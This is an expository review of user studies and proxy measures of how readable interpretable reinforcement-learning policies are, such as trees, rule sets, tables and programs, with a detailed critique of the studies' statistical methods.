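Lage and colleagues studied decision sets, collections of if-then rules that a reader can consult in any order. They paid people online to answer questions about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one the researchers supplied, or say whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right.

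The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's output, and how often the relevant facts appeared. They also varied the number of intermediate concepts, which are combinations of facts that the rules treat as a unit. On the ward, for example, "stretched" might mean "two patients are pushing, or one is in surgery". A policy can define this word once and reuse it, or write out the whole combination each time. The table gives the estimated change in response time.

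| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Both effects of intermediate concepts were statistically significant for medicines and for meals. The effects of extra rules and terms were significant in only one domain, and the effect of repetition was not significant in either. Designers of decision sets often try to keep rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition, but these results suggest they should worry more about intermediate concepts and length.

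None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Complexity may still do harm, because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer instead of making more mistakes, and a nurse in a hurry may not be able to take longer. The type of question did affect accuracy. Participants made more errors on "what if" questions than when working out a recommendation, and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them.

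The results also come from a select group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Excluding them makes the comparisons cleaner, but the failures also matter to anyone designing a policy for non-expert users, because more than half of the recruits could not reliably use short sets of rules after a tutorial.

The extra time for named concepts surprised the researchers, who had expected names to make the rules easier to use. It also seems to conflict with the advice to explain policies in high-level terms, but the aliens' concepts were new to everyone, so participants had to look up and remember each definition, whereas a nurse already knows what "active labour" means. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare a tree with meaningful names to one with meaningless names, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average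 preference for meaningful names was 1.54, not far below the 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10. It therefore seems best to use concepts that readers already know rather than invent new ones.

### One fact per question, or several?

A question that combines several facts can shorten a decision tree, because one weighted sum may replace many separate tests. But the reader then has to do arithmetic and work out how the facts trade off against each other. Whether the shorter tree is worth that effort depends partly on whether the combination is meaningful.

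Kohler and colleagues argued in 2024 that their tests on the difference between two quantities remain easy to understand. This is true in the video game Pong, where the difference is how far the player has to move. But the same method also produced a program for fertilising maize that first tests whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and subtracting days from nitrogen has no obvious meaning.

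A program can be short, accurate and built from familiar facts, yet still obscure a simple idea by combining those facts in odd ways. The fertiliser program copied a human-written rule that applies 27 units of fertiliser after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. It matched the rule's actions perfectly, and an agricultural expert confirmed that it relied on sensible facts, but a farmer would surely prefer the original rule.

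### Tree, list, table or program

The same policy can also take different written forms. The two-question policy for the labour ward fits in a table with three rows, one for each action. The caesarean row, for example, lists both conditions, that the woman is not in active labour and that an operating room is free. Each row is complete on its own, and exactly one applies in any situation.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with trees and rules. Participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured speed, accuracy and confidence, and tables gave the best results. The participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, so the study is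 more relevant to non-expert users than a study of programmers would be. However, the models had only two classes, and a table gets long quickly when many facts matter, unless some rows can be merged.

A rule in an ordered list can't be understood on its own, because it applies only if none of the earlier rules do. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people described the behaviour of decision sets faster and more accurately than that of ordered lists. This advantage depends on the rules in a set not contradicting each other.

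How a tree is drawn also matters. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, people strongly preferred a diagram to a tree in plain text, by an average of 2.31 on the scale from −3 to 3. They had just spent most of the survey using similar diagrams, which probably strengthened this preference. They also preferred shorter branches on the left, but by an average of only 0.56. Later experiments comparing trees with text for driving policies show that the format people prefer may not be the one they understand best.

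A program is often a tree written as text, with "if" and "else" in place of branches. Programmers are used to this format, and 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Kohler and colleagues' Pong program as more interpretable than the policies from three other methods. The researchers said they still needed to test people outside machine learning. The survey suggests that a nurse should at least get the same policy as a diagram.

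### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a learning method may produce thousands of candidate policies. Researchers therefore often use a proxy, a quantity that a computer can measure in place of human understanding. The simplest proxies count the leaves, rules or numbers in a model, but these counts are hard to compare across types of model. For example, it isn't obvious how many decision tree leaves are as hard to read as one layer of a neural network.

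Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two proxies that work for any type of policy. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

Both measurements depend heavily on the software that runs the policy. In the group's 2024 work, trees with 64 questions took an average of 79 microseconds per action as Python programs, but 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library's format. This difference doesn't reflect how hard the trees are to read, so the 2025 method first "unfolds" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python that performs one basic operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score even when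 their sizes were very different.

The researchers then distilled neural networks for games and control tasks into about 40,000 simpler policies. These were weighted sums, trees that tested one fact per question, trees whose questions combined facts, and small neural networks. Trees were easier to follow than networks when judged by running time, but when judged by size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which is consistent with Lipton's argument. No type offered the best trade-off between readability and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on both proxies in lunar lander, and a tree did best in Pong. In Seaquest, where the policy receives 180 facts about the game, none of the simpler policies scored high enough to count as solving it.

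Kohler and colleagues support their proxies by pointing out that the results agree with earlier user studies and that software can verify better-scoring networks faster. The results match those studies only on broad findings, such as that trees are easier to follow than networks and that size affects readability. Nobody read the 40,000 policies, so the scores can't show that a person could follow any particular one.

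The proxies, running time and size, don't capture whether a policy follows a pattern that is easy to remember. In one of the paper's examples, the mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb out of a valley. The policy calculates three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one each for pushing left, not pushing and pushing right, and takes the action with the highest total. If the car is near the bottom, at position −0.5, and moving right at 0.01, the totals are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the totals are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. Near the bottom, the policy is roughly "push the way the car is already moving". Weights that followed no such pattern would need the same arithmetic, so their running time and size would be the same.

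Names cause a similar problem. Replacing "active_labour" with "f7" throughout a program would shorten the text without lengthening the calculations. The program would then score better on a proxy based on text size, although readers clearly prefer meaningful names. However, unlike a leaf count, running time would reflect the computation a pairwise scheduling tree requires, as long as the researchers timed the whole decision and not just one comparison.

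A language model can at least take names and meaning into account. In 2024, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed scoring policies written as programs by having a large language model explain them. Kohler and colleagues object that this is too slow for experiments with thousands of policies. The scores may also be invalid, a problem their 2024 paper raises about language-model explanations in general. A model that already knows how to play Pong may explain a program well from memory, without having understood it. A capable model may also understand code that a nurse could not, so its success is weak evidence that she would understand it. Language models might be more useful for finding policies that would confuse even a patient expert.

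The pruning method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* uses the simplest proxy, the number of leaves. It first merges any question whose answers all lead to the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour. It then runs the policy, counts how often each part of the tree is used, and removes the parts used least. If the reward falls too far, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. In a version of lunar lander, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4, still above the 200 that counts as solving the task. A version with 117 leaves averaged only 149, so the reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. Rewards varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be noise.

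Leaf count is most useful here because all the versions come from one tree and use the same facts in the same format. But Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with at most 11 leaves, so their results can't show how much easier a 32-leaf tree is to read than a 1,024-leaf one, or whether 32 leaves is few enough. Removing rarely used branches could also be dangerous on a ward, where the branch for an emergency might be needed only once in several hundred decisions. The reward check would protect that branch only if emergencies came up during the test runs and the reward penalised mishandling them. The paper acknowledges that leaf count may not match what people find easy to understand, and concludes that "controlled user studies remain necessary".

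## How do user studies test whether people can follow a policy?

The most direct way to find out whether people can follow a policy is to show it to them and ask what it would do. The user studies behind the claims about decision trees all use much the same task, in which participants trace the policy by hand:

1. The researchers show a participant a policy and explain how to read it.
2. They give her a state, usually as a list of numbers.
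3. She works out which action the policy would choose and enters it.
4. The researchers record her answer and the time she took.
5. After several states, she rates the policy by agreeing or disagreeing with a set of statements.

Researchers often compare two formats, such as a tree and a neural network, by asking every participant to use both, which is called a within-subjects design. Someone who reads quickly will probably be quick with both formats, so differences between people distort the comparison less than if each person used only one. But people improve with practice and get tired, so the researchers need to vary which format comes first.

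### One trial with two policies

Suppose (the numbers and both policies are invented) that a participant has to predict what a cart-pole policy would do. The policy balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and positive numbers mean "to the right". She sees this state:

| Fact | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Cart position | 0.3 |
| Cart velocity | −0.2 |
| Pole angle | 0.05 |
| Pole's turning speed | 0.4 |

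She sees a decision tree beside it. The top question is whether the pole's turning speed is above 0.1. If it is, the policy pushes right. Otherwise, the action depends on a second question about the pole's angle. The turning speed is 0.4, so she enters "right" after one comparison.

Later, she gets the same state with a very simple network. The score for "left" is the cart's position plus its velocity, and the score for "right" is the pole's angle plus its turning speed. The network chooses the action with the higher score. She works out 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, and enters "right" again. This takes longer, although every weight is either 0 or 1. With ordinary weights such as 0.37, four facts and two actions would require eight multiplications for each state.

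Response times indicate how much effort participants needed to trace the policy, but they are hard to interpret without the participants' answers, because a quick response may be a guess. With only two actions to choose from, someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

Ratings show how the policy seemed to the participant. In the study by Silva and colleagues, participants rated favourable statements, such as "The model's logic is easy to follow", and unfavourable ones, such as "The model is difficult to understand", from 1 ("very strongly disagree") to 7 ("very strongly agree"). Researchers normally reverse the scores for unfavourable statements before combining the answers, so a 2 becomes a 6. Mixing the two kinds stops a participant who agrees with everything from giving a policy a high score.

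### Cart pole with a tree, a list and a simplified network

Silva and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 15 participants, whose backgrounds they don't describe. Each participant received three policies for cart pole: a discretised tree, a discretised decision list and a neural network. Participants predicted each policy's action in five states and then rated the policy. The researchers expected them to find the tree and the list more interpretable than the network, and to finish sooner with them.

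The researchers tested the tree and the list as trained, but they simplified the network. The best network for cart pole had no hidden layers, so it did little more than calculate weighted sums. The researchers still thought it too complicated for the questionnaire, so they binarised its weights, allowing each only two possible values, to make the calculation easier and less frustrating. After the questionnaire, they showed participants the full network, and participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given that one.

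The type of policy had a clear effect on both measures. For ratings, the overall test gave F(2,28) = 19.12, where F compares the differences between policies with the variation that policy type doesn't explain. The test for completion times used each person's ranking of the three times and gave Q(2) = 26. The maximum Q for 15 people and three policies is 30, so participants' times must have fallen in much the same order. For each measure, the probability of a result at least this extreme would be below 0.0001 if the type of policy made no real difference (p < 0.0001).

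Follow-up tests then compared the tree and the list with the network:

| Compared with the simplified network | Ratings | Completion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | t = 6.02 | z = −4.07 |
| Decision list | t = 4.24 | z = −5.23 |

A larger t means that a policy's ratings were further above the network's, and a more negative z means that its times were further below the network's. All four differences had p-values below 0.0001. The tree had the larger lead in ratings and the list had the larger lead in speed, but Silva and colleagues report no test comparing the two. If both t values use the same measure of error, as they normally would, the difference between their ratings would have a t of about 1.78. This is weak evidence with so few people, so the study gives no good reason to prefer either the tree or the list.

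The main gap is that the researchers asked for predictions but did not report how many were correct. People finished sooner with the tree and the list, probably because these were easier to trace, but possibly because people were less careful with them. Only the error rates could rule out the second explanation.

The ratings are also narrower than the paper's claim that trees and lists improve "interpretability and usability". The researchers analyzed both qualities together, and the five statements they print as examples are all about whether the policy makes sense or is easy to read, not whether it would help someone do a task.

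Simplifying the network made the arithmetic easier, so the difference in time would presumably have been larger with the full network. But it may also have made the policy worse, because a network with binarised weights won't always choose the same action as the original. Silva and colleagues don't report how long the simplified network could balance the pole. One of the statements participants rated was that the decision-making process "does not make sense", so if the network made odd choices, its low ratings could reflect those choices as well as its unreadable format.

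### Choosing among three tasks

The user study by Paleja and colleagues is closer to scheduling, and it measured correctness as well as time. According to the main text, twenty adult university students completed an anonymous online survey. They used a discretised tree and a neural network to predict which task a scheduler would choose next. The researchers tested three hypotheses:

- Trees are more interpretable than neural networks, as measured by a 13-item questionnaire that participants answered after using each model.
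- Trees are quicker to validate, as measured by the time participants took to work out the output.
- Trees are easier to simulate, as measured by how often participants got the output right.

"Validate" here means only that participants worked out what the model would choose. They did not have to judge whether the choice was good. The researchers used the questionnaire to score two kinds of understanding separately. "Model interpretability" was whether participants understood the parts of the model, and "process interpretability" was whether they understood how to get from an input to an output.

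In the user study, artificial schedulers chose among just three tasks, whereas the researchers measured accuracy on a problem with 20. Each of the three tasks had a utility of 1, 2 or 3, and a hidden preference determined whether a scheduler favoured the highest or the lowest task number. The paper's main text puts this problem in a class where one worker's schedule depends on another's, but the supplement puts it in a class without such dependencies. The supplement's label fits its description of the problem better. The study therefore shows how people trace a small choice, but not how they cope with the deadlines, waiting times and shared space that make scheduling hard.

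The researchers trained the smallest tree and the smallest network that could make this choice almost perfectly. They then rounded the tree's thresholds and the network's weights to the nearest 0.25. In the labour-ward network, for example, the weights 3.1 and −0.4 would become 3 and −0.5. Rounding reduced accuracy by about 2% but kept the survey to a reasonable length. They randomized the order of the tree and the network.

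This comparison is fairer than one between a trained tree and a network with binarised weights, because both models had to be nearly perfect at the same problem. However, both models were very small. Tracing a large network by hand would be hopeless, but a tree for 20 tasks with deadlines would also be much harder to trace than the one in the survey.

The supplement describes three ways for a model to choose a task. A *standard* model takes in the whole situation and gives a probability for each task. A *pointwise* model looks at one task at a time and gives each its own score. A *pairwise* model compares two tasks at a time, as the personalised trees do. The researchers compared the pairwise tree with all three kinds of network, and the tree had better ratings and more correct answers each time. The table shows the p-values:

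| Network compared with the pairwise tree | Model rating | Process rating | Time | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Pointwise | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | 0.37 | below 0.05 |
| Pairwise | below 0.01 | below 0.05 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The top row shows the result in the main text, which the paper uses to support its claim that its method produces "more interpretable and easier-to-use models than neural networks". But the two models in that row differ both in format and in whether they compare tasks in pairs, which only the tree does. The bottom row is better evidence about trees in particular, because both models compare tasks in pairs and differ only in format. The tree also does well in that comparison, which gives its lowest p-values for time and correct answers.

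The exception is the pointwise network, over which the tree had no significant advantage in time. This may be because three tasks need three calculations with the network but up to six passes through the tree. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, a pairwise tree could become slower to use than a small pointwise network on problems of realistic size, where the difference in the number of steps is much larger.

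A pointwise tree might avoid this problem while keeping the yes-or-no questions. The researchers had the models needed to test this. In the supplement, they promise comparisons between trees that use different kinds of reasoning, but the survey results there compare only trees with networks. The missing comparison might be more useful than the others to someone designing a scheduling system, because it would show how much of the reader's work comes from comparing tasks in pairs.

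It is also unclear how many people took part. The main text reports twenty participants, but the supplement reports 35 responses, "14 of standard, 11 of pointwise, and 15 of counterfactual", where "counterfactual" means pairwise. These groups add up to 40, not 35, and no single group or pair of groups adds up to twenty. The researchers removed nonsensical responses, such as letters where numbers should be, but they don't say how many or whether the group sizes are from before or after this step.

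The main text and the supplement describe different study designs. In the main text, the same students used the pairwise tree and the network. In the supplement, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of reasoning, so a participant in the pairwise group would have used a pairwise tree and a pairwise network, but not a standard network. If the supplement is correct, only the bottom row of the table compares the same people using both models. The other two rows compare different people, which affects whether the researchers chose suitable statistical tests.

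The written results also consist almost entirely of p-values, and the scores are in a chart. The p-values suggest that the tree's advantage was not due to chance, but they don't show whether it saved participants five seconds or five minutes, which a hospital choosing between the two formats would need to know.

### Recent studies with a tree and no comparison

More recent studies keep the tracing task but sometimes drop the comparison. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, distilled neural policies for two Atari games into simpler models, including decision trees. Their method extends SILVER, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a policy's decisions and builds a readable policy from these estimates. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, developed the method further and repeated the human study with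 almost the same design.

In both studies, participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. They answered four questions about what a single decision tree would do, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded participants' answers and response times. Qian and Zhao's 30 participants all had training in reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether someone without that training, such as a nurse, could do the task. Qian and colleagues had 50 participants and charted their education and experience with reinforcement learning, but did not compare beginners with experts.

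Participants did not need to understand the game to answer the questions. Before building the tree, the method turns each game image into 16 numbers that have no names. The second of the four questions in *ReShap* gives these values:

| Feature | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Feature 2 | 6187.522 |
| Feature 4 | 765.015 |
| Feature 12 | 6892.513 |

To follow one path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree that Qian and Zhao describe, a reader goes left three times, because feature 12 is below 14,173.283, feature 4 is below 2,304.729, and feature 2 is below 6,694.608. She then reaches action 7, one of nine possible moves. The path doesn't show whether the policy was avoiding a ghost or going after a pellet. Both papers list the lack of meaningful features as a limitation.

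It is also unclear which tree the participants in the later study used. Qian and colleagues say they based the questions on the Ms. Pac-Man tree shown in their paper. But that tree first tests feature 13, which none of the four questions provides. The path they trace through it then tests features 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 2 and 20 instead of several thousand. The questions use the same three features as the path in the earlier paper, with values on the same scale, so the participants probably traced the earlier tree or one much like it.

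The two papers build their trees differently. Qian and Zhao fitted theirs to 36 states they selected as lying on the boundaries between actions. Qian and colleagues instead used every state that the neural policy visited in 1,000 games, so a single ending of their tree covers more than 76,000 recorded states. If the participants traced Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, their answers don't show how readable the new method's trees are.

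*ReShap* shows a tree cut off after three questions to make it legible, but its game scores come from the full tree. The full tree matched the neural policy's score almost exactly. However, a person who can follow three questions may not be able to follow the full tree, and the shortened version may sometimes choose a different action. To support a claim that one policy is both readable and good, a study has to measure readability and performance on the same tree.

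Qian and colleagues present the answers, response times and trust ratings as charts, without averages or significance tests. The discussion sections of both papers cover the policies' game scores and, in places, how often the simpler models agreed with the neural policies, but not the participants' results. Both papers conclude that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but this conclusion is weakly supported without an accuracy figure or an average trust rating.

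Better reporting would not fully solve the problem, because the study did not compare the tree with any other kind of policy. If, hypothetically, 90% of the answers were correct, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine moves, the result would show that these participants could trace this tree, but not that a tree is easier to follow than a list, a table or a small network. People might have done just as well with any of these on questions that require only three comparisons. Qian and colleagues propose testing several kinds of readable policy in future studies.

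The trust ratings have the same weakness. Both papers describe a second task in which participants watch pairs of game clips, one from the neural policy and one from the readable policy, and rate their trust in each. This would compare the two policies, although participants could judge the clips without reading either one. But the only trust measure the papers define in detail is the overall rating of the tree after the four questions. An average of 4 out of 5 could mean that people trusted the tree because they had read it or because they had answered the questions easily, or that they would have given any competent game-playing program a 4.

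A study without a comparison can still be useful if it reports accuracy and time against a standard set in advance. For example, a hospital might require nurses to predict a policy's action correctly within ten seconds in 95% of cases. A tree could be far better than a neural network and still miss that target, so the significance tests in the two 2020 studies would not show whether a tree meets it. Tracing studies would be most useful if they compared several formats and reported accuracy and time for each.

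## What do the significance tests in these studies establish?

Paleja and colleagues report "p < 0.05" for the claim that their models are more interpretable than neural networks. They scored each student's answers, compared the scores for the tree with those for the network, and calculated how often a gap that large would arise if the two were equal.

### From ratings to a p-value

Suppose 20 participants each rate a tree and a network on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rate the tree 0.6 points higher. This difference varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the differences follow a bell curve, about three in ten people prefer the network.

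Another group of 20 would have given a different average. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary between such groups, and here it is 1.2/√20, or 0.268. Dividing the average by its standard error gives t = 0.6/0.268 = 2.24. If people rated the two formats equally on average, a t at least this far from zero would occur in about 4% of studies, so p is about 0.04. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

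The p-value is calculated by assuming there is no difference, so it can't give the probability that this assumption is true. It therefore doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the tree is better.

The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.16 points, calculated by a method that captures the true average difference in 95% of studies. The tree's real advantage could therefore be too small to notice or more than a full point. Dividing the average difference by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, which makes it easier to compare studies that use different scales.

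These results depend on each person having rated both the tree and the network. If 20 people had instead rated the tree and 20 others the network, with the same averages and a standard deviation of 1.2 in each group, differences between people would no longer cancel out. The standard error would rise to 0.38, t would fall to 1.58 and p would be about 0.12.

### Which test suits which data

The calculation above is a paired t-test. The two 2020 studies also used several others:

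| Test | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Paired t-test | The same people use two formats, and the differences roughly follow a bell curve |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The same people use two formats, but a few extreme values could distort the average |
| Repeated-measures ANOVA | The same people use three or more formats, and the data are fairly regular |
| Friedman's test | The same people use three or more formats, and only the order of each person's results counts |
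| Post-hoc tests, such as Tukey's or Dunn's | An overall test has found a difference, and the researchers want to know which formats differ |

Response times often call for a test based on ranks, since one participant who stops to answer the phone can shift the average. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes response time as easy to measure but "very noisy". In a Wilcoxon test, researchers rank the differences by size, then add up the ranks separately for time saved and time lost. Suppose four people save 5, 8, 12 and 40 seconds with a tree, and a fifth loses 3 seconds. The loss is the smallest difference, so it gets rank 1, and the savings get ranks 2 to 5, which add up to 14. There are 32 possible combinations of savings and losses for five people, and four are at least this lopsided, so p = 4/32 = 0.125.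 A saving of 400 seconds instead of 40 would give the same result, because it would still have rank 5.

Silva and colleagues compared three formats, so they used ANOVA for the ratings and Friedman's test for the times. A repeated-measures ANOVA adjusts for each person's tendency to give high or low ratings, then compares the variation between formats with the remaining variation. Friedman's test ranks each person's three times from fastest to slowest and adds up the ranks for each format. Either test can show that the formats are not all alike, but only post-hoc tests show which ones differ.

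### How large were the differences?

A small p-value doesn't necessarily mean a large difference, because the p-value also depends on the number of participants. With 80 people instead of 20, the same invented ratings would give t = 4.47 and p below 0.0001, but the standardised effect would still be 0.5.

Silva and colleagues' results include no effect sizes, but the printed statistics are enough to calculate them. For the ratings, the ANOVA result was F(2, 28) = 19.12. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that the format accounts for after setting aside differences between people, is therefore (19.12 × 2)/(19.12 × 2 + 28), or about 0.58. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.14 is large. For the times, dividing Friedman's Q of 26 by its maximum of 30 gives a Kendall's W of about 0.87, where 1 would mean that the formats fell in the same order of time for everyone.

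Dividing the post-hoc t values by √15 gives standardised effects of about 1.55 for the tree over the network and 1.09 for the list over the network. These t values reproduce the F value almost exactly, so the researchers must have used the same measure of error in all the tests. The comparison between the tree and the list therefore has a t of about 1.78, with p around 0.09 before any correction.

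The z values reported for the post-hoc tests on times are too large for a test that ranks times within each person. With 15 people, the z values from such a test for the network against the tree and against the list can add up to at most 8.22, but the reported values add up to 9.30. Silva and colleagues probably used the version of Dunn's test for independent groups, which ranks all 45 times together. If so, almost all the network times were longer than all the tree and list times, so the main conclusion still holds.

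The correct version would still change some details. If the researchers rounded Q to the nearest whole number and no times were tied, the rank totals must have been 44 for the network, 30 for the tree and 16 for the list. The p-value for the tree's advantage over the network would then be about 0.01 instead of below 0.0001. The list would also have been faster than the tree for at least 14 of the 15 participants, a comparison the researchers don't report.

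Paleja and colleagues mostly print only thresholds, such as "p < 0.05", which give a rough idea of the effect sizes. Suppose that the same 20 students used both models, as the main text indicates, and that each threshold is the strictest of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 that the result met. The standardised effect would then be between 0.47 and 0.64 for each rating and between 0.64 and 0.87 for correct answers. Even if a rating's effect were 0.64, its 95% interval would run from about 0.15 to 1.1, so the students' preference for the tree could be anything from slight to very strong.

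### What a study with 20 people can detect

A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 20 participants and a paired t-test, a study has at least 80% power only for standardised effects of about 0.66 or more, which would be 0.8 points in the invented example. For an effect of 0.5, the power is about 56%, and reaching 80% would take 34 participants.

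*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that low power also exaggerates the effects a study finds. With 20 participants, a result is significant only if the observed effect is at least 0.47. If the true effect were 0.3, every significant result in the tree's favour would overstate it by more than half.

Fifteen participants were enough for Silva and colleagues because the difference between the network and the other formats was very large. They would be far too few to compare two well-designed trees, or a tree with a table, where the differences are likely to be smaller. Someone designing software for a hospital ward would need those comparisons, because no one is proposing to show nurses a list of network weights.

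In some recent studies, researchers used power calculations to choose their sample sizes in advance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gives a target of 100 participants for a Friedman test with three measurements per person, the same design that Silva and colleagues used with 15 participants. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which had six separate groups, the researchers calculated that they needed 318 people, recruited 320 and kept 316.

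Studies of learned policies can still be small. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had 38 valid participants in three groups. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had 80% power only for standardised effects of at least 0.86 on their first hypothesis and 1.12 on their second, so they sensibly described the work as exploratory.

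### Passing a normality test

Both 2020 studies report Shapiro-Wilk tests, which check whether data depart from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Levene's tests, which check whether groups vary equally. None gave a significant result, but this is weak evidence that the data were normal, because departures are hard to detect in small samples. For example, a sample of twenty values from a flat distribution passes a Shapiro-Wilk test roughly four times in five.

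Some of these checks were also not the most relevant ones. A paired t-test requires the differences between each person's two scores to be roughly normal, and Paleja and colleagues don't specify whether they tested the differences or the original scores. Levene's test checks whether the two sets of scores vary equally, which a paired t-test doesn't require. A repeated-measures ANOVA requires sphericity, meaning that the differences between scores on two formats vary by the same amount for every pair of formats. Silva and colleagues report no test of it.

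These gaps probably matter little. The t-test is robust to moderate departures from normality, and even the most conservative standard correction for a lack of sphericity would leave Silva and colleagues' p-value for ratings below 0.001. The gaps matter more for results close to the significance threshold, such as the ratings in the study by Paleja and colleagues. Reporting a Wilcoxon test alongside the t-test would have shown whether those results depend on the assumption of normality.

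### Twelve tests and no reported correction

Each additional significance test adds another chance of a false positive. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) describe a study that tested for links between astrological signs and over 200 diseases. Without a correction for the number of tests, people born under Leo appeared more likely to be in hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding, and those born under Sagittarius with a broken upper arm.

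Paleja and colleagues report four tests in the main text and eight in the supplement. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the twelve would be 46% at the 0.05 threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.004. Only two of the printed results certainly meet this threshold, both from comparing the pairwise tree with the pairwise network, for time (p = 0.001) and correct answers (p < 0.001). Others may meet it too, but they are reported only as "p < 0.01", which is not precise enough to tell.

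Chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because eleven of the twelve tests were significant and all eleven favoured the tree. There is also a reasonable case against correcting for all twelve, because the hypothesis about interpretability involved two ratings, one for the model and one for the process of using it. If the researchers required both ratings to be significant to accept the hypothesis, they needed no correction, since requiring both makes a false positive less likely. If either would have been enough, each should have been tested at a threshold of 0.025. The paper doesn't specify which rule applied.

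Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect, because it sets a stricter threshold for significance. With 20 participants and twelve tests, it raises the smallest effect that can be detected with 80% power from 0.66 to about 0.93. The increase was proportionally larger in the survey research in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). With 100 cases, a single paired t-test could detect an effect of 0.28, but correcting for comparisons among 37 language models raised this to 0.48. Choosing a few important comparisons in advance is usually better than running many and correcting for all of them.

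### Which scores were paired?

The supplement to the paper by Paleja and colleagues indicates that each student used only one kind of reasoning. If so, the tests also have a more basic problem, because the "paired" comparisons between the pairwise tree and the pointwise network used scores from different people.

The text doesn't explain how the researchers formed the pairs. With 11 responses in the pointwise group and 15 in the pairwise group, at least four people would have had no partner. If the researchers matched people arbitrarily, the test could still be valid, but it would discard data and gain nothing from the pairing. If the order of the data reflected something about the participants, the p-values could be misleading. An ordinary two-sample t-test, or a rank test for independent groups, would have avoided these problems because neither requires pairs.

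The same problem would affect the main result, because the standard network and the pairwise tree also belong to different groups. Only the comparison between the pairwise tree and the pairwise network would be naturally paired.

The supplement's description of another test seems to contain a copying error. It reports a Wilcoxon test "on the per-model time" but then concludes that people got more answers right with the tree than with the pointwise network. The researchers probably tested the correctness scores, but the text doesn't confirm this.

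### One statement or a whole scale?

A Likert item is a single statement that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a Likert scale is a set of related items whose scores researchers add up. Schrum and colleagues explain that the difference matters because the answers to one item have an order but no fixed spacing. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not be the same size as the step from "disagree" to "neutral". Statisticians disagree about whether a t-test is suitable for such data. Using one on the total of several items is less disputed, and errors in individual answers also tend to average out in the total.

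Schrum and colleagues recommend using at least four questionnaire items to measure any complex attitude. The 13-item questionnaire that Paleja and colleagues used is therefore a better basis for a t-test than the single 1-to-5 trust rating in the Ms. Pac-Man studies.

Adding up 13 answers makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Researchers often check this with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. A value of 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. Neither 2020 study includes alpha in its results. Alpha is also a weak check for long questionnaires, because it rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is only 0.2, four items give an alpha of 0.50, but 13 give 0.76. Schrum and colleagues therefore also recommend factor analysis, which can show whether the items measure one attitude or several.

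A validated scale is one that researchers have already tested for these properties. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most researchers wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from earlier work. This makes results hard to compare across studies, because ratings may be sensitive to the wording of each question, as Gyevnar and Towers note. The HRI Scale Database, which Saad, Roesler and colleagues described in 2026, should make suitable scales for human-robot interaction easier to find. It rates each scale on 13 questions about how its developers built and tested it.

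### How common are these problems?

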